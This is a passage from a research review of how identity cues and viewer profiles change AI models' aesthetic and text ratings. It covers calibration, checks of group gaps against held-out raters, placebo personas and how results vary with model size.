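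Large models don't do better in the empathy results either. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are among the four models with the biggest advantage for men. Their developers haven't published their sizes, but all three were among the most capable models tested. Within InternVL2.5, agreement with women fell more for the 26B model than for the 1B model.

Studies of other kinds of bias disagree about size as well:

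- Ridoy and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen3-VL. When the viewer changed from a young adult to an older one, the average pleasantness rating on a seven-point scale fell by 0.020 for the 8B model, 0.219 for the 32B model and 0.226 for the 235B model. The larger models responded much more to age, with no clear gain in accuracy.
- Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, showed 23 models pictures of two people and asked questions such as which one was the secretary, where the right answer was always "unknown". Qwen2.5-VL chose "unknown" 13% of the time at 3B and 85% at 72B. InternVL3.5 rose from 26% at 1B to 57% at 8B, then fell to 38% at 38B.
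- *Edu-MMBias* (2026), which tests social bias in educational settings, found that bias fell with size in the LLaVA series. In Qwen3-VL, it was highest at 8B and lower at 32B.

*Melange* concerns the people in the pictures rather than the viewer, so it can't directly refute a claim about aesthetic judgments. But Rezaei and colleagues warn against general claims that scale reduces bias, and the InternVL2.5 scores are no reason to exempt aesthetics from that warning. The scores support only the narrower claim that, within one series, the overall mix of answers varied less from cue to cue as the models got larger. Even that may not be about demographics, since smaller models might change their answers more after any edit to the prompt, including one that doesn't describe the viewer.

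## Whether the changes follow real differences between groups

An identity cue can change many of a model's answers without bringing them closer to what people with that identity prefer. Fidelity is how far the changes follow real differences between groups, and measuring it requires ratings from people who have stated their age, gender or background. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad measured it in November 2026 for Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, an open multimodal model that Alibaba released in 2024. For every human rating in their data, the model rated the same picture twice, once with a short profile of the rater and once without. The researchers then checked whether each apparent success had a simpler explanation.

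### EVA and the profile cards

They used 2,000 photographs from PARA, 4,000 artworks from LAPIS and all 4,070 photographs in EVA (Explainable Visual Aesthetics). EVA's photographs come from AVA, a photo-contest collection also used to train the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. According to *Unveiling The Factors of Aesthetic Preferences with Explainable AI* (2023), each EVA photograph has 30 to 40 ratings on a scale from 0 ("least beautiful") to 10 ("most beautiful"). The raters also judged light and color, composition and depth, quality, and content.

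Dufaux (2020), in *Online experiment on Explainable Visual Aesthetics*, invited subscribers to a vision-science mailing list to take part. Volunteers filled in some basic information, went through a short tutorial and scored as many pictures as they liked. EVA's raters are therefore less uniform than PARA's hired annotators, and a few keen volunteers could supply much of a group's data. The dataset records each rater's age, gender, region, photographic experience and eyesight.

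Each profile is a card made by filling in a fixed template from one rater's record. A PARA card might describe a woman aged 22 to 25 with a university education, some competence in art and little experience of photography, followed by five personality scores. The card gives much more detail than AesBiasBench's single trait, and the model answered on the raters' own scale instead of choosing among three words. With a card, the model was told to play that exact person and let the person's traits affect "how critical or generous" it was. Without a card, it was told to be an impartial judge and rate the picture as a typical viewer would.

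### Correcting for how the model uses the scale

Qwen rated most pictures similarly and too generously, so its raw scores predicted average human ratings worse than giving every picture in a dataset the same rating would have. This alone doesn't show that the model can't tell good pictures from bad ones.

Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad therefore calibrated the scores with a curve that maps them to the human scale without reversing the order of any two. They fitted the curve to human ratings of half of the images and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves. If they had fitted and tested it on the same images, the curve could have matched random variation in those ratings and made the model look more accurate than it is.

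The table shows the average error in predicting a picture's mean human rating, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Raw, with profiles | Raw, without | Calibrated, with profiles | Calibrated, without | Same guess for every picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARA | 0.182 | 0.127 | 0.062 | 0.056 | 0.103 |
| EVA | 0.110 | 0.124 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.081 |
| LAPIS | 0.161 | 0.174 | 0.073 | 0.079 | 0.105 |

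The raw scores would also have been misleading about the profiles. On EVA, the profiles seem to help before calibration, but the prompt without them does slightly better afterwards. On PARA, they seem to do serious harm, but calibration cuts the difference from 0.055 to 0.006. Most of the raw difference therefore came from how the two prompts made the model use the rating scale. This looks like a shift common to all the profiles, which gives no information about the people they describe.

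### The panel without profiles

After calibration, the panel with profiles had an error of 0.062 on PARA, well below the 0.103 for a constant guess, but this improvement can't be credited to the profiles. The panel without profiles did better on both sets of photographs, and it answered the same number of times, so neither panel had the advantage of averaging more answers.

The researchers asked the model the same question 26 times using greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely answer, so the ratings were nearly identical and amounted to a single judgment. That judgment, once calibrated, predicted the average viewer's rating of a photograph better than a panel of simulated viewers did.

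But all three differences are too small to notice in an app, even though their 95% intervals exclude zero. On PARA's scale of 1 to 5, the profiles raised the error by about 0.02 points. On LAPIS, they lowered it by about two-thirds of a point out of 100.

The prompt without profiles asked for a typical viewer's rating, which may have given it an advantage in predicting average ratings. Profiles should help more in predicting individual ratings, which often differ from the typical viewer's, but including the person's own profile changed the calibrated error only slightly. The error was 0.126 with the profile and 0.122 without it on PARA, 0.156 and 0.155 on EVA, and 0.212 and 0.216 on LAPIS.

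PARA's raters also said how much they liked a picture's content and whether they would share it, which are more personal questions than overall quality. Using the profiles made predictions of the average answer slightly worse for both questions.

Different profiles often produced the same rating. Qwen gave 42 to 53% of the photographs the same score under every profile tested. A related experiment used ten profiles from PARA, describing six women and four men aged 18 to 40, ranging from beginners to experts in art. Qwen rated a photograph of a cat 80 out of 100 under all ten profiles and suggested only three different changes across them. After an image editor made some of those changes, Qwen rated the result 70 under all ten profiles and suggested removing the cat's green eyes each time.

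That experiment covered 100 photographs and kept whichever edits the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scored highest. Requests from the ten profiles raised the score by 0.170 on average, and a fixed instruction to improve the picture raised it by 0.164. Eight generic instructions used in turn raised it the most, by 0.187, although none was tailored to the picture or the viewer. Most of the gain probably came from choosing among many candidate edits.

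### Checking the gaps against different raters

Profiles could still capture differences between groups even if they don't improve the overall error. For each picture, Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad divided the raters by a trait such as age and calculated the gap between the groups' average ratings. They did the same with the model's calibrated ratings under those people's profiles. If *q* is a real gap and *p* the predicted one, their measure of agreement is

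Σpq / √(Σp² × Σq²),

where the sums run over all pictures and pairs of groups. It is 1 if the predicted gaps are proportional to the real ones and negative if they mostly point the other way.

A model could score well here without having learned anything about the trait. Suppose the older people who rated a painting happen to be especially interested in art. Their cards mention this interest, so the model predicts higher ratings for them, and their real ratings are also high. The predicted age gap then matches the real one, but only because of who happened to rate that painting.

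To prevent this mistake, the researchers randomly split each group's raters for each picture in half. They compared the gap predicted from one half's profiles with the gap in the other half's real ratings, and repeated the split 20 times. The table's last column estimates the best agreement possible given the noise in the human ratings.

| Dataset and trait | Same raters | Other raters | Best attainable with other raters |
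|---|---|---|---|
| LAPIS, interest in art | 0.330 | 0.229 | 0.262 |
| LAPIS, nationality | 0.121 | 0.021 | 0.231 |
| LAPIS, age | 0.087 | −0.008 | 0.056 |
| PARA, photography experience | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.195 |
| PARA, art experience | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.154 |
| PARA, age | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.244 |
| EVA, photographic experience | −0.176 | −0.126 | no estimate |
| EVA, age | −0.074 | −0.033 | 0.433 |

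Some drop between the first two columns is inevitable, because half of the raters give a noisier average than all of them. The researchers therefore also compared each half's predictions with its own ratings. For interest in art this made no difference (0.227 against 0.229), so the smaller number of raters explains the whole drop. For age on LAPIS, agreement was 0.097 with the same half but −0.008 with the other half, so the apparent success on age had depended on the particular raters.

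The human ratings in PARA show an age gap large enough to detect, but the model reproduced none of it. Stating an age might change a model's answers, but this model's changes did not follow the differences between PARA's age groups. This matters for AesBiasBench, where most models' default assessments came closest to those of people aged 22 to 25.

The researchers ran a similar check on 898 pairs of AI-generated images, for which they had 23,445 votes and each voter's country, language or both. Qwen's majority choice matched the human majority on 65.9% of pairs, against 60.0% for a rule that always picked the image from the more popular generator. When the researchers used only half of the voters' profiles and compared the result with the other half's votes, the lead shrank from 5.9 percentage points to 0.4 (61.9% against 61.5%). The first comparison alone would have overstated how much the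 profiles added.

The random halves don't remove every quirk of individual raters. Each picture has its own split, so the same person can be in different halves for different photographs. If a few harsh young volunteers rated hundreds of EVA's photographs, their harshness would appear in both halves and look like a property of their age group. Assigning each rater to the same half for the whole dataset would be a stricter test.

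### Removing the average gap

Qwen came close to the best attainable agreement on only one trait, interest in art. But people with a strong interest in art tend to rate all paintings higher, so a model could do well on this trait just by adding a few points to every rating for them.

Suppose the real gaps on three paintings are 4, 5 and 6 points, and the model predicts 3, 1 and 2. The formula gives an agreement of 0.88, because all the gaps have the same sign. Subtracting the average from each set leaves −1, 0 and 1 for the real gaps and 1, −1 and 0 for the predictions, and the agreement falls to −0.5. The model correctly predicted that art lovers are more generous, but it was wrong about which painting has the largest gap.

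Removing the average gaps this way cut Qwen's agreement on interest in art to 0.032, which is statistically distinguishable from zero but far too small to be useful.

After the same subtraction, the gaps in one half of the human raters didn't predict the gaps in the other half either. LAPIS therefore contains no detectable pattern that a model could have matched, so this result isn't necessarily a failure by the model.

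PARA is a better test of this because its human ratings do contain such patterns. With average gaps removed, the best attainable agreement is about 0.16 for age and 0.13 for photography experience. Qwen reached −0.002 for age and 0.019 for photography experience, neither distinguishable from zero.

A correct average gap is still somewhat useful, because if art lovers really do rate paintings higher, raising their predicted ratings makes the predictions more accurate. But this doesn't require a multimodal model. A lookup table of the average gaps between groups, built from other raters and other pictures, agreed with the real gaps about as well as Qwen did on interest in art (0.245 against 0.233). On PARA's age groups, the table's agreement was 0.106 and Qwen's was 0.022, even though Qwen had the advantage of being compared with the same raters described on its cards.

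Average errors can also make a model look biased against groups with very few raters. After calibration, Qwen's predictions for LAPIS were too high by 0.27 of the scale for Tunisians and too low by 0.23 for Turks, but the dataset has only one rater of each nationality. Among the seven nationalities with at least 20 raters, the errors differed by only 0.06. On PARA, the average error was at most 0.03 for every group, including women and men.

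### Gaps that run the wrong way

On EVA, Qwen predicted gaps between groups that ran opposite to the real ones. Among human raters, amateur photographers and people aged 21 to 25 were the harshest, while beginners and professionals were more generous, as were younger and older people. Qwen's ratings instead rose with age and experience. It would have predicted amateurs' ratings better without the profiles.

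In the reversal for age, Qwen's ratings varied only about a twelfth as much as people's did, so the model came closer to ignoring age than to stereotyping it. The reversal for photographic experience was stronger, but the two halves of the human raters didn't produce consistent gaps from one photograph to the next. The lookup table reached 0.172, so there is some real difference to match, but its size is uncertain.

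The prompt's instruction to let traits determine how generous the viewer is may have contributed to this error. A simple rule such as "more experience, higher rating" would satisfy that instruction and produce the error. Repeating the test without that instruction would show whether the error comes from the prompt or from the model's associations.

### What the comments reveal

Qwen also wrote a one-sentence comment explaining each rating. The researchers trained a simple classifier to guess one trait on the card from the words of the comment, and tested it on comments written for other raters. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a comment from the right group above one from another group, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

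| Dataset | Trait to guess | AUC, comments with profiles |
|---|---|---|
| PARA | art experience | 0.58 |
| EVA | photographic experience | 0.70 |
| LAPIS | interest in art | 0.70 |

The classifier performed at chance on comments written without profiles, so it wasn't simply using clues in the pictures. Deleting every word that appears on any card changed the results by at most 0.0003, so it wasn't just picking up the cards' wording either, although paraphrases could remain. On EVA, only 0.3% of the comments contained such a word before the deletion.

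On EVA, the comments revealed the stated level of experience fairly well, but the ratings differed between levels in the opposite direction from those of real raters. Someone reading the comments might find the simulated amateur convincing, but the datasets contain no comments by real raters, so nobody can check whether amateurs write like that.

### How far one model's results reach

These results all come from one two-year-old model with about seven billion parameters. Newer models may do better, and nobody has run the same checks on the 19 models in AesBiasBench. The audit also didn't cover emotions or compare predicted gaps between women and men with real ones, so it can't show whether that benchmark's most striking result, the switch toward men on the empathy task, follows a real difference.

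Greedy decoding also hides small effects. If a profile changes the probability of the rating 7 from 0.50 to 0.45 and that of the rating 8 from 0.30 to 0.40, the model still answers 7. The results therefore show that the profiles rarely changed the most likely answer in a useful way, but not whether they shifted the underlying probabilities.

Averaging all possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, could recover such shifts. *Undertone* (Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim, 2026) did this with six open models rating photographs without profiles. For every model and on both datasets, the weighted average predicted people's mean ratings better than the single most likely answer did. Nobody seems to have repeated the profile audit this way.

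The prompt with a profile also has the model role-play a viewer, while the prompt without one has it act as an impartial judge, so the small gain on paintings could come from the role-play rather than the profiles. The LAPIS role-play prompt includes a line about some people loving abstract art and others liking only figurative work, while the version without a profile has only a general line about tastes differing widely. Giving each simulated viewer someone else's profile would be a cleaner comparison. The rest of the wording would stay the same, so any loss of accuracy would show how much the right profile had contributed.

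### Models trained on profiles or ratings

A model that hasn't learned to use a profile may just need training. In *Enhancing Zero-shot Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Profile-aware Multimodal LLM*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built P-MLLM, a system trained to use viewers' profiles. They left an existing language model unchanged and added trained modules that control which visual information reaches it as it processes the profile. The system needs no past ratings from the viewer. They describe its performance as competitive and say it remains effective with coarse profiles.

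Researchers usually score personalized assessment systems by rank correlation. For each person, they compare the system's predicted order of some new pictures with the person's own order, then average the results over people. A person's general generosity doesn't affect this score, because adding a point to every picture's rating leaves the order unchanged. The one group difference that Qwen reproduced well was in general generosity, so it would add almost nothing to Qwen's score.

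The benchmark site Wizwand lists Wang and colleagues' system at 0.557 on PARA and 0.413 on LAPIS. It gives no score for the system without profiles, so these figures can't show what the profiles add. For a rough comparison, Jadhav and colleagues' average of six ordinary multimodal models, with no profiles and no training on aesthetic ratings, scored 0.600 on PARA and 0.281 on LAPIS. A model they fitted to other people's ratings scored 0.640 and 0.421, also without information about the viewer. The test raters may differ between the two studies, but these results suggest that a system can reach 0.557 on PARA while treating all viewers alike.

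Hayashi and colleagues found that commercial language models predicted individual taste poorly from written descriptions of the viewer, though they gave the models no example ratings and didn't try to improve the prompts. In the same study, models trained on people's ratings and traits consistently beat a model that predicted only the average rating. This is some evidence that profiles help predict taste, but part of the improvement may have come from using the traits to recognize individual raters, as models trained on LAPIS seem to have done.

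PRAC, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2026, learns mainly from 10 or 100 of the viewer's ratings. It starts with a multimodal model trained to predict the distribution of the public's ratings of a picture. It then selects pictures for the viewer to rate, favoring those for which it predicts disagreement and those for which the viewer's profile changes its prediction. It trains on the viewer's ratings, then combines the resulting model with models of six other people with similar taste.

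The table shows the rank correlations for 40 PARA raters.

| System | 10 ratings | 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting model, trained on randomly chosen pictures | 0.634 | 0.672 |
| With selected pictures | 0.640 | 0.701 |
| Full PRAC, with similar people's models added | 0.707 | 0.733 |
| Best earlier method in the comparison | 0.702 | 0.716 |

PRAC gains 0.073 over its starting model with 10 ratings and 0.061 with 100, but only 0.005 and 0.017 over the best earlier method. It uses profiles only to select pictures, a step that adds 0.006 with 10 ratings and 0.029 with 100. That step also favors pictures on which people disagree, so its gain isn't due to profiles alone. With 10 ratings, nearly all the improvement comes from people with similar taste, whom PRAC finds through their ratings rather than their demographics.

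The starting model is also a weak baseline. Jadhav and colleagues point out that an older network trained on PARA scored 0.681 before it had seen any of the person's ratings. PRAC scored 0.707 with 10 ratings, only 0.026 higher, so most of its score reflects taste that PARA's raters share.

Jadhav and colleagues separated shared from personal taste more directly. They learned from other raters how people tend to differ, then used a person's own ratings to adjust that person's predictions. They tested this on 200 PARA raters from the benchmark in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) and on 200 raters from LAPIS.

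| Information about the person | PARA | LAPIS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.640 | 0.421 |
| 10 ratings | 0.648 | 0.532 |
| 100 ratings | 0.676 | 0.627 |

On photographs, even 100 ratings improve the prediction only slightly, which leaves little room for a profile to help. On artworks, the gain is more than five times as large, so a system has much more personal taste to learn, though that taste doesn't necessarily follow demographic lines.

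When the researchers also replaced each PARA rater's 100 ratings with ratings from random other people, the correlation fell by 0.051. This test is like giving a simulated viewer the wrong card, and the drop shows that the system had learned something about the individual. However, the method pulls its predictions toward majority taste, so it works least well for people whose taste is unlike that of any rater it learned from.

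## The same comparison in judgments of text

The two-prompt comparison comes from research on text. Researchers have asked whose opinions a language model gives by default and whether naming a group in the prompt brings its answers closer to that group's. They have also tried controls that AesBiasBench lacks.

### Opinion surveys

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the answer options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, using the similarity measure based on earth mover's distance that Occhipinti and colleagues later adopted. They called agreement "representativeness" when the prompt contained only the question, and "steerability" when it also described a group.

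By default, every model was further from the American public as a whole than any of the 60 groups was. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, agreed most with people who had lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback agreed most with liberal, educated and wealthy people.

But similarity fell for both rich and poor. The base model davinci had a similarity of 0.801 with people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 with people earning $100,000 or more. Text-davinci-003, a later model trained on human feedback, came closest to the rich, but its figures for the same two groups were only 0.692 and 0.708. On most questions it put more than 99% of its probability on one option, so it could match a group's most common view but not the disagreement within the group.

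To measure steerability, Santurkar and colleagues described 22 groups in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a reply to a question about the respondent's background, and as an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. For each question, they kept the wording that came closest to the group's real answers. This favors the identity prompts, because the default had only one score per question. If the three wordings were no better than the default on average, but their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, picking the best of the three would add about 0.04 by chance.

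Even with this advantage, the gains were modest. They also looked like a common shift, because they were about the same size for most groups and so left the gaps between groups in place.

### Offensive comments and polite emails

Rating a comment for offensiveness resembles rating a picture more than answering a survey does, because people react to a particular item. The POPQUORN dataset includes ratings of Reddit comments for offensiveness and work emails for politeness, both on five-point scales. The raters were Americans who stated their gender, age, race and education.

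Sun, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, had nine models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, rate these texts. On politeness, every model's default ratings were closer to White raters' averages than to those of Black or Asian raters, by 0.07 to 0.27 points. On offensiveness, most models were also closest to White raters, but one was closer to Black raters than to White raters. Gender made less difference. Five models were closer to women's ratings than to men's on politeness, by at most 0.065 points, and only one was on offensiveness.

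Group size could explain part of the racial gap. POPQUORN has far fewer Black and Asian raters than White raters, so many of the averages for those two groups are one person's rating, which makes them noisier. On offensiveness, the standard deviation was 1.27 for Black raters and 0.79 for White raters.

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by comparing default answers with individual ratings. It tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are also among the 19 models in AesBiasBench. Both models' answers were still further from Black raters' scores than from White raters' scores, by about 0.2 points on offensiveness and 0.15 on politeness. There was no clear difference between Asian and White raters or between women and men. All the recorded traits together explained less than 2% of the variation in the distance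 between the models' answers and individual ratings.

Sun and colleagues then named the group in the question, as in "How offensive does a White person think the following text is?" Nine models and five groups give 45 comparisons per task.

| Effect on agreement with the named group | Offensiveness | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly closer | 25 | 7 |
| No significant change | 10 | 19 |
| Significantly further away | 10 | 19 |

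Asking how offensive a White person would find a comment produced the most reliable gains, helping eight of the nine models. Most models already matched White raters more closely than any other group.

Refusals make some of the other results harder to interpret. When asked how offensive a Black person would find a comment, GPT-3.5 failed to give a valid rating for 71% of comments, compared with 1% when the prompt specified no identity. Its apparent gain for Black raters may therefore reflect which comments it rated.

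### Zodiac signs and house numbers

When an identity prompt changes a rating, the cause may be the group it names, the extra text, or the role-playing. Comparing the rating with the default can't show which of these caused the change.

Schäfer and colleagues therefore added a placebo prompt, which assigned the model a persona using facts that shouldn't affect the rating. It gave the persona's height, zodiac sign, house number and favorite color, and said the persona enjoyed food, sleep or friends. The demographic prompt had the same form but listed gender, race, age, occupation and education. The table shows how far each prompt moved the ratings from the default, in points on the five-point scale.

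| Prompt | GPT-4o, offensiveness | Claude, offensiveness | GPT-4o, politeness | Claude, politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Placebo | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

In three of the four comparisons, the irrelevant facts changed the ratings more than the demographic facts did. Without the placebo, a reader could easily attribute GPT-4o's whole 0.19 to sensitivity to identity.

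The placebo figures can't simply be subtracted from the demographic ones. Both measure the average size of a change and ignore its direction, so two prompts with the same figure could have moved ratings in opposite directions. Both also include run-to-run noise, because Schäfer and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

Schäfer and colleagues conclude that demographic facts have more systematic effects than placebos. Their figures support this for one trait, age. Claude's politeness ratings moved by 0.16 when the person was 18 to 24 and by 0.26 when the person was over 65, with a fairly steady rise in between. No placebo value moved them by more than 0.21.

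Another of their examples is weaker because zodiac signs produced nearly as wide a spread as gender did. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings moved by 0.29 for non-binary people, 0.20 for women and 0.18 for men. They moved by 0.29 for people born under Cancer and 0.21 for Geminis.

An image test could use the prompt "As a person living at number 12, please analyze the provided image" and keep the rest of the template. The placebo facts need some care, since a height of two meters suggests a man.

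### Comparing whole distributions of ratings

Occhipinti and colleagues ran the most thorough of these comparisons in September 2026. They tested 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks: rating the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets. The first two tasks use POPQUORN, so the results for race are not independent of the earlier studies. In all, 971 people gave 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts. The researchers calculated the paired change on each text for each group that had rated it.

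Their example of a comment that four men and four women rated the same on average, but with different distributions, also includes the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gave to each answer. From these, one can calculate Llama's similarity to both groups under every prompt:

| Llama's answers | Similarity to men's ratings | Similarity to women's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Profile of a man | 0.91 | 0.80 |
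| Profile of a woman | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The paired change is positive for both genders, at about +0.15 for men and +0.04 for women. Yet Llama's answer as a man matched the women's labels better than its answer as a woman did. Under the woman's profile, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which only two of the four women had chosen. One comment with eight raters proves nothing about the model in general, but it shows that a paired change can miss this kind of mismatch unless each answer is also compared with the other group's labels.

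#### Default answers

Averaged over the three tasks, the default answers were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. The average gap between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, which developers further train to follow requests. A gap of 0.089 equals moving more than a third of the probability by one step on the five-point scale. Average gender gaps were below 0.01.

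When the researchers kept only one randomly chosen rating per group for each text, most of the gaps for base models shrank substantially, and a few reversed. The gaps also shrank for instruction-tuned models, but the racial gap kept its direction in every one. The education result was less stable across tasks. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models gave ratings closest to those of people with a high-school education or less.

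#### Who gained and who lost

Describing the rater improved average agreement for 10 of the 11 base models. It made almost no difference to the average for instruction-tuned models, because gains for some groups offset losses for others. With the description, these models agreed more with White raters, men, and people with a college degree or a high-school education, and less with Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees.

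Occhipinti and colleagues summarize this as helping majority groups and harming minority groups, and they count women among the groups disadvantaged by known biases. The summary fits the results for race and gender better than those for education, where people with graduate degrees lost and people with the least schooling gained.

The losses were largest on offensiveness, where agreement fell by 0.074 for Black raters, by 0.035 for Asian raters and for women, and by 0.087 for Black women. No minority group lost agreement on politeness. Larger models agreed better with people overall, but the profiles helped them no more than they helped smaller models.

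#### Why agreement changed

The researchers compared how far each profile moved the models' average rating with how far that group's ratings differed from the overall average. Women's ratings of offensiveness were almost identical to the overall average, but describing the rater as a woman raised the ratings of instruction-tuned models by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Black raters rated comments 0.052 more offensive than average, but describing the rater as Black raised the models' ratings by 0.080.

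On politeness, every profile that stated only a race or a gender raised the models' ratings. The models' default ratings averaged 0.38 and the human ratings averaged 0.58, so almost any increase improved agreement. On offensiveness, the models that raised their ratings most lost the most agreement, with a correlation of −0.93. Much of the change in agreement therefore came from a common upward shift in ratings that happened to improve agreement on politeness and reduce it on offensiveness.

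Comparing two profiles with each other removes that common shift. The next table compares the difference between two groups of people with the difference between the models' answers under the two matching profiles. It uses the researchers' averages for instruction-tuned models.

| Task | Groups compared | Difference between people | Difference between models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.106 |
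| | Asian minus White | +0.015 | +0.036 |
| | women minus men | −0.003 | +0.043 |
| Politeness | Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.048 |
| | Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.022 |
| | women minus men | −0.004 | −0.011 |
| Intimacy | Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.047 |
| | Asian minus White | −0.030 | +0.018 |
| | women minus men | +0.029 | +0.014 |

The models got the direction right in six of the nine rows and came close to the right size in two. Random guessing would get four or five directions right, so this is only weak evidence that the models have learned something true about the groups. It is still more favorable than the researchers' own reading. They note that describing the rater as Asian raised politeness ratings, although Asian raters gave lower ones. But the Asian profile raised ratings less than the White profile did, and the difference between the two was almost exactly the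 right size.

Occhipinti and colleagues suggest instruction tuning as a possible source of the unequal effects, because the profiles improved base models' agreement with every group. They compare 11 pairs of models that differ in this training, which gives better evidence than comparing unrelated models. But the base models also started from lower agreement, and by default they rated comments as more offensive than people did. Most profiles lowered those ratings, which could bring base models closer to nearly every group even if the models had little information about how the groups differ. Tuning may have changed the direction of this common shift more than it damaged any information the models had about the groups.

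### Three ways to mention a woman

Studies of identity prompts use at least three kinds of wording, and each asks the model for something different.

"Answer as a woman" is an instruction to play a role, and AesBiasBench, Schäfer and colleagues, and Occhipinti and colleagues all use a version of it. Sun and colleagues instead requested a prediction about other people, as in "What would a woman say?" "I am a woman" only gives information about the user. Someone who says this before asking about a photograph may want an answer suited to her taste, or may just want the model's opinion. Ignoring her gender is not an error if she wants the model's opinion, but ignoring the word "woman" in a request for a prediction leaves the question unanswered.

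In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) studied the third situation. They signalled the user's gender, race or age to seven models in six ways, then asked for advice, judgments or writing help. For each kind of cue, they checked 24 combinations of task and trait for significant differences between groups. Stating the trait in the user's message produced differences in 20 combinations. Including a real person's earlier conversation, which never stated the trait, produced them in nine, and putting a name in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) produced them in only one.

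They suggest that a model may take an explicit statement as a request to personalize the answer. AesBiasBench's results are therefore probably weak evidence of how a model treats users whose identity it could only guess. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, earlier dialogue and explicit labels, and its title also implies that results from one kind of cue may not hold for another.

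Small changes within one kind of wording can also matter. Occhipinti and colleagues repeated their test with an interview in which the model stated the profile in the first person ("I am White") instead of reading "you are White". For instruction-tuned models, the average paired change fell by another 0.020 and became negative for all 16 groups. The new wording hardly changed the results for base models.

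In an earlier study, *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 17 models how a person with a given profile would rate or classify a text. Adding the profile changed up to 80% of a model's answers on one dataset. But rewording the instruction without changing its meaning changed up to 35%, and also changed many answers when the prompt contained no profile. Models that changed more answers did not become more accurate.

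Beck and colleagues did find accuracy gains of up to eight percentage points. But they compared a majority vote across several profiles with a single default answer, and voting can remove errors by itself. They also had no information about the real raters for five of their seven datasets, so they borrowed profiles from another dataset. Accuracy still improved on some of those five, and those gains can't have come from the profiles describing the real raters.

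### Longer profiles and profiles in pictures

AesBiasBench's prompts state one trait at a time, while Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad's cards list many. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the traits recorded in five datasets, using five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The models' agreement with people usually peaked at one to three traits and fell when the prompt included every trait. On toxicity, for example, Mistral's agreement score rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt stated the rater's LGBTQ status and politics. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no identity in the prompt, and adding race cut Llama's score from 0.349 to 0.252.

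The peak comes partly from searching over combinations of traits. Eight traits can form 8 single-trait prompts, 28 pairs and 56 triples, but only one prompt with all eight. Kamruzzaman and colleagues plot the best score for each number of traits, and the best of 56 noisy scores will tend to beat a single one even if no trait matters. Choosing the combination on half of the texts and scoring it on the other half would remove this advantage. Some of the decline is real, since on toxicity the full profile did significantly worse than no profile for most models. A detailed card could therefore have made the model do worse in Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad's audit, and a shorter one might have done better.

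A multimodal model can also receive an identity as a picture. In *A Thousand Words or An Image*, Broomfield, Sharma and Kumar (2025) presented 40 invented people to five multimodal models, using either text or a generated portrait that showed each person's work and surroundings. Some portraits also had a one-line description printed at the bottom. Two language models then scored how well the multimodal models' answers fitted the person.

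| How the model received the identity | GPT-4o, consistency with the person | Llama 3.2 11B, consistency with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 3.44 | 2.79 |
| Portrait | 3.03 | 1.90 |
| Portrait with printed description | 3.91 | 2.55 |

Both models often overlooked details in the portraits, although GPT-4o did best when it could read the description inside the image. The questions covered age, occupation and location but not gender, and they tested role-playing rather than taste. Showing a model the user's profile photo would probably affect its aesthetic judgments less than stating the user's age, but nobody has measured this.

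### What carries over to images

Occhipinti and colleagues, whose text study covered the most models, found almost no gender gap, while in AesBiasBench the default judgments of 17 of 19 models were closest to women's on every task. Differences between the models tested can't fully explain this contrast, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both closest to women when judging the appeal of PARA's photographs, but Schäfer and colleagues found no clear gender difference for either model on text.

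The skew could be specific to pictures, or could come from PARA's raters and the way Li and colleagues built the group labels. The two results may also differ less than they appear to, because AesBiasBench counts even the smallest leads.

The text result for education changed from task to task, so it only partly resembles the result on PARA, where most models' default assessments were closest to those of university graduates. PARA's raters were also probably Chinese, while POPQUORN's were American. There is little reason to expect a model's defaults to match the same group across such different judgments. Even within the opinion surveys that Santurkar and colleagues studied, the group a model matched best overall was its best match on only 39 to 62% of topics.

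Stating a gender in the prompt has more similar effects in the two fields. Telling instruction-tuned models to answer as women reduced their agreement with women on offensiveness, as it did for most models on AesBiasBench's emotion task. The cause is fairly clear in the text study, where the models changed their ratings when answering as women although women's real ratings were close to average. Li and colleagues could use PARA's emotion ratings to check whether the same thing happened with photographs.

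## What would count as demographic bias

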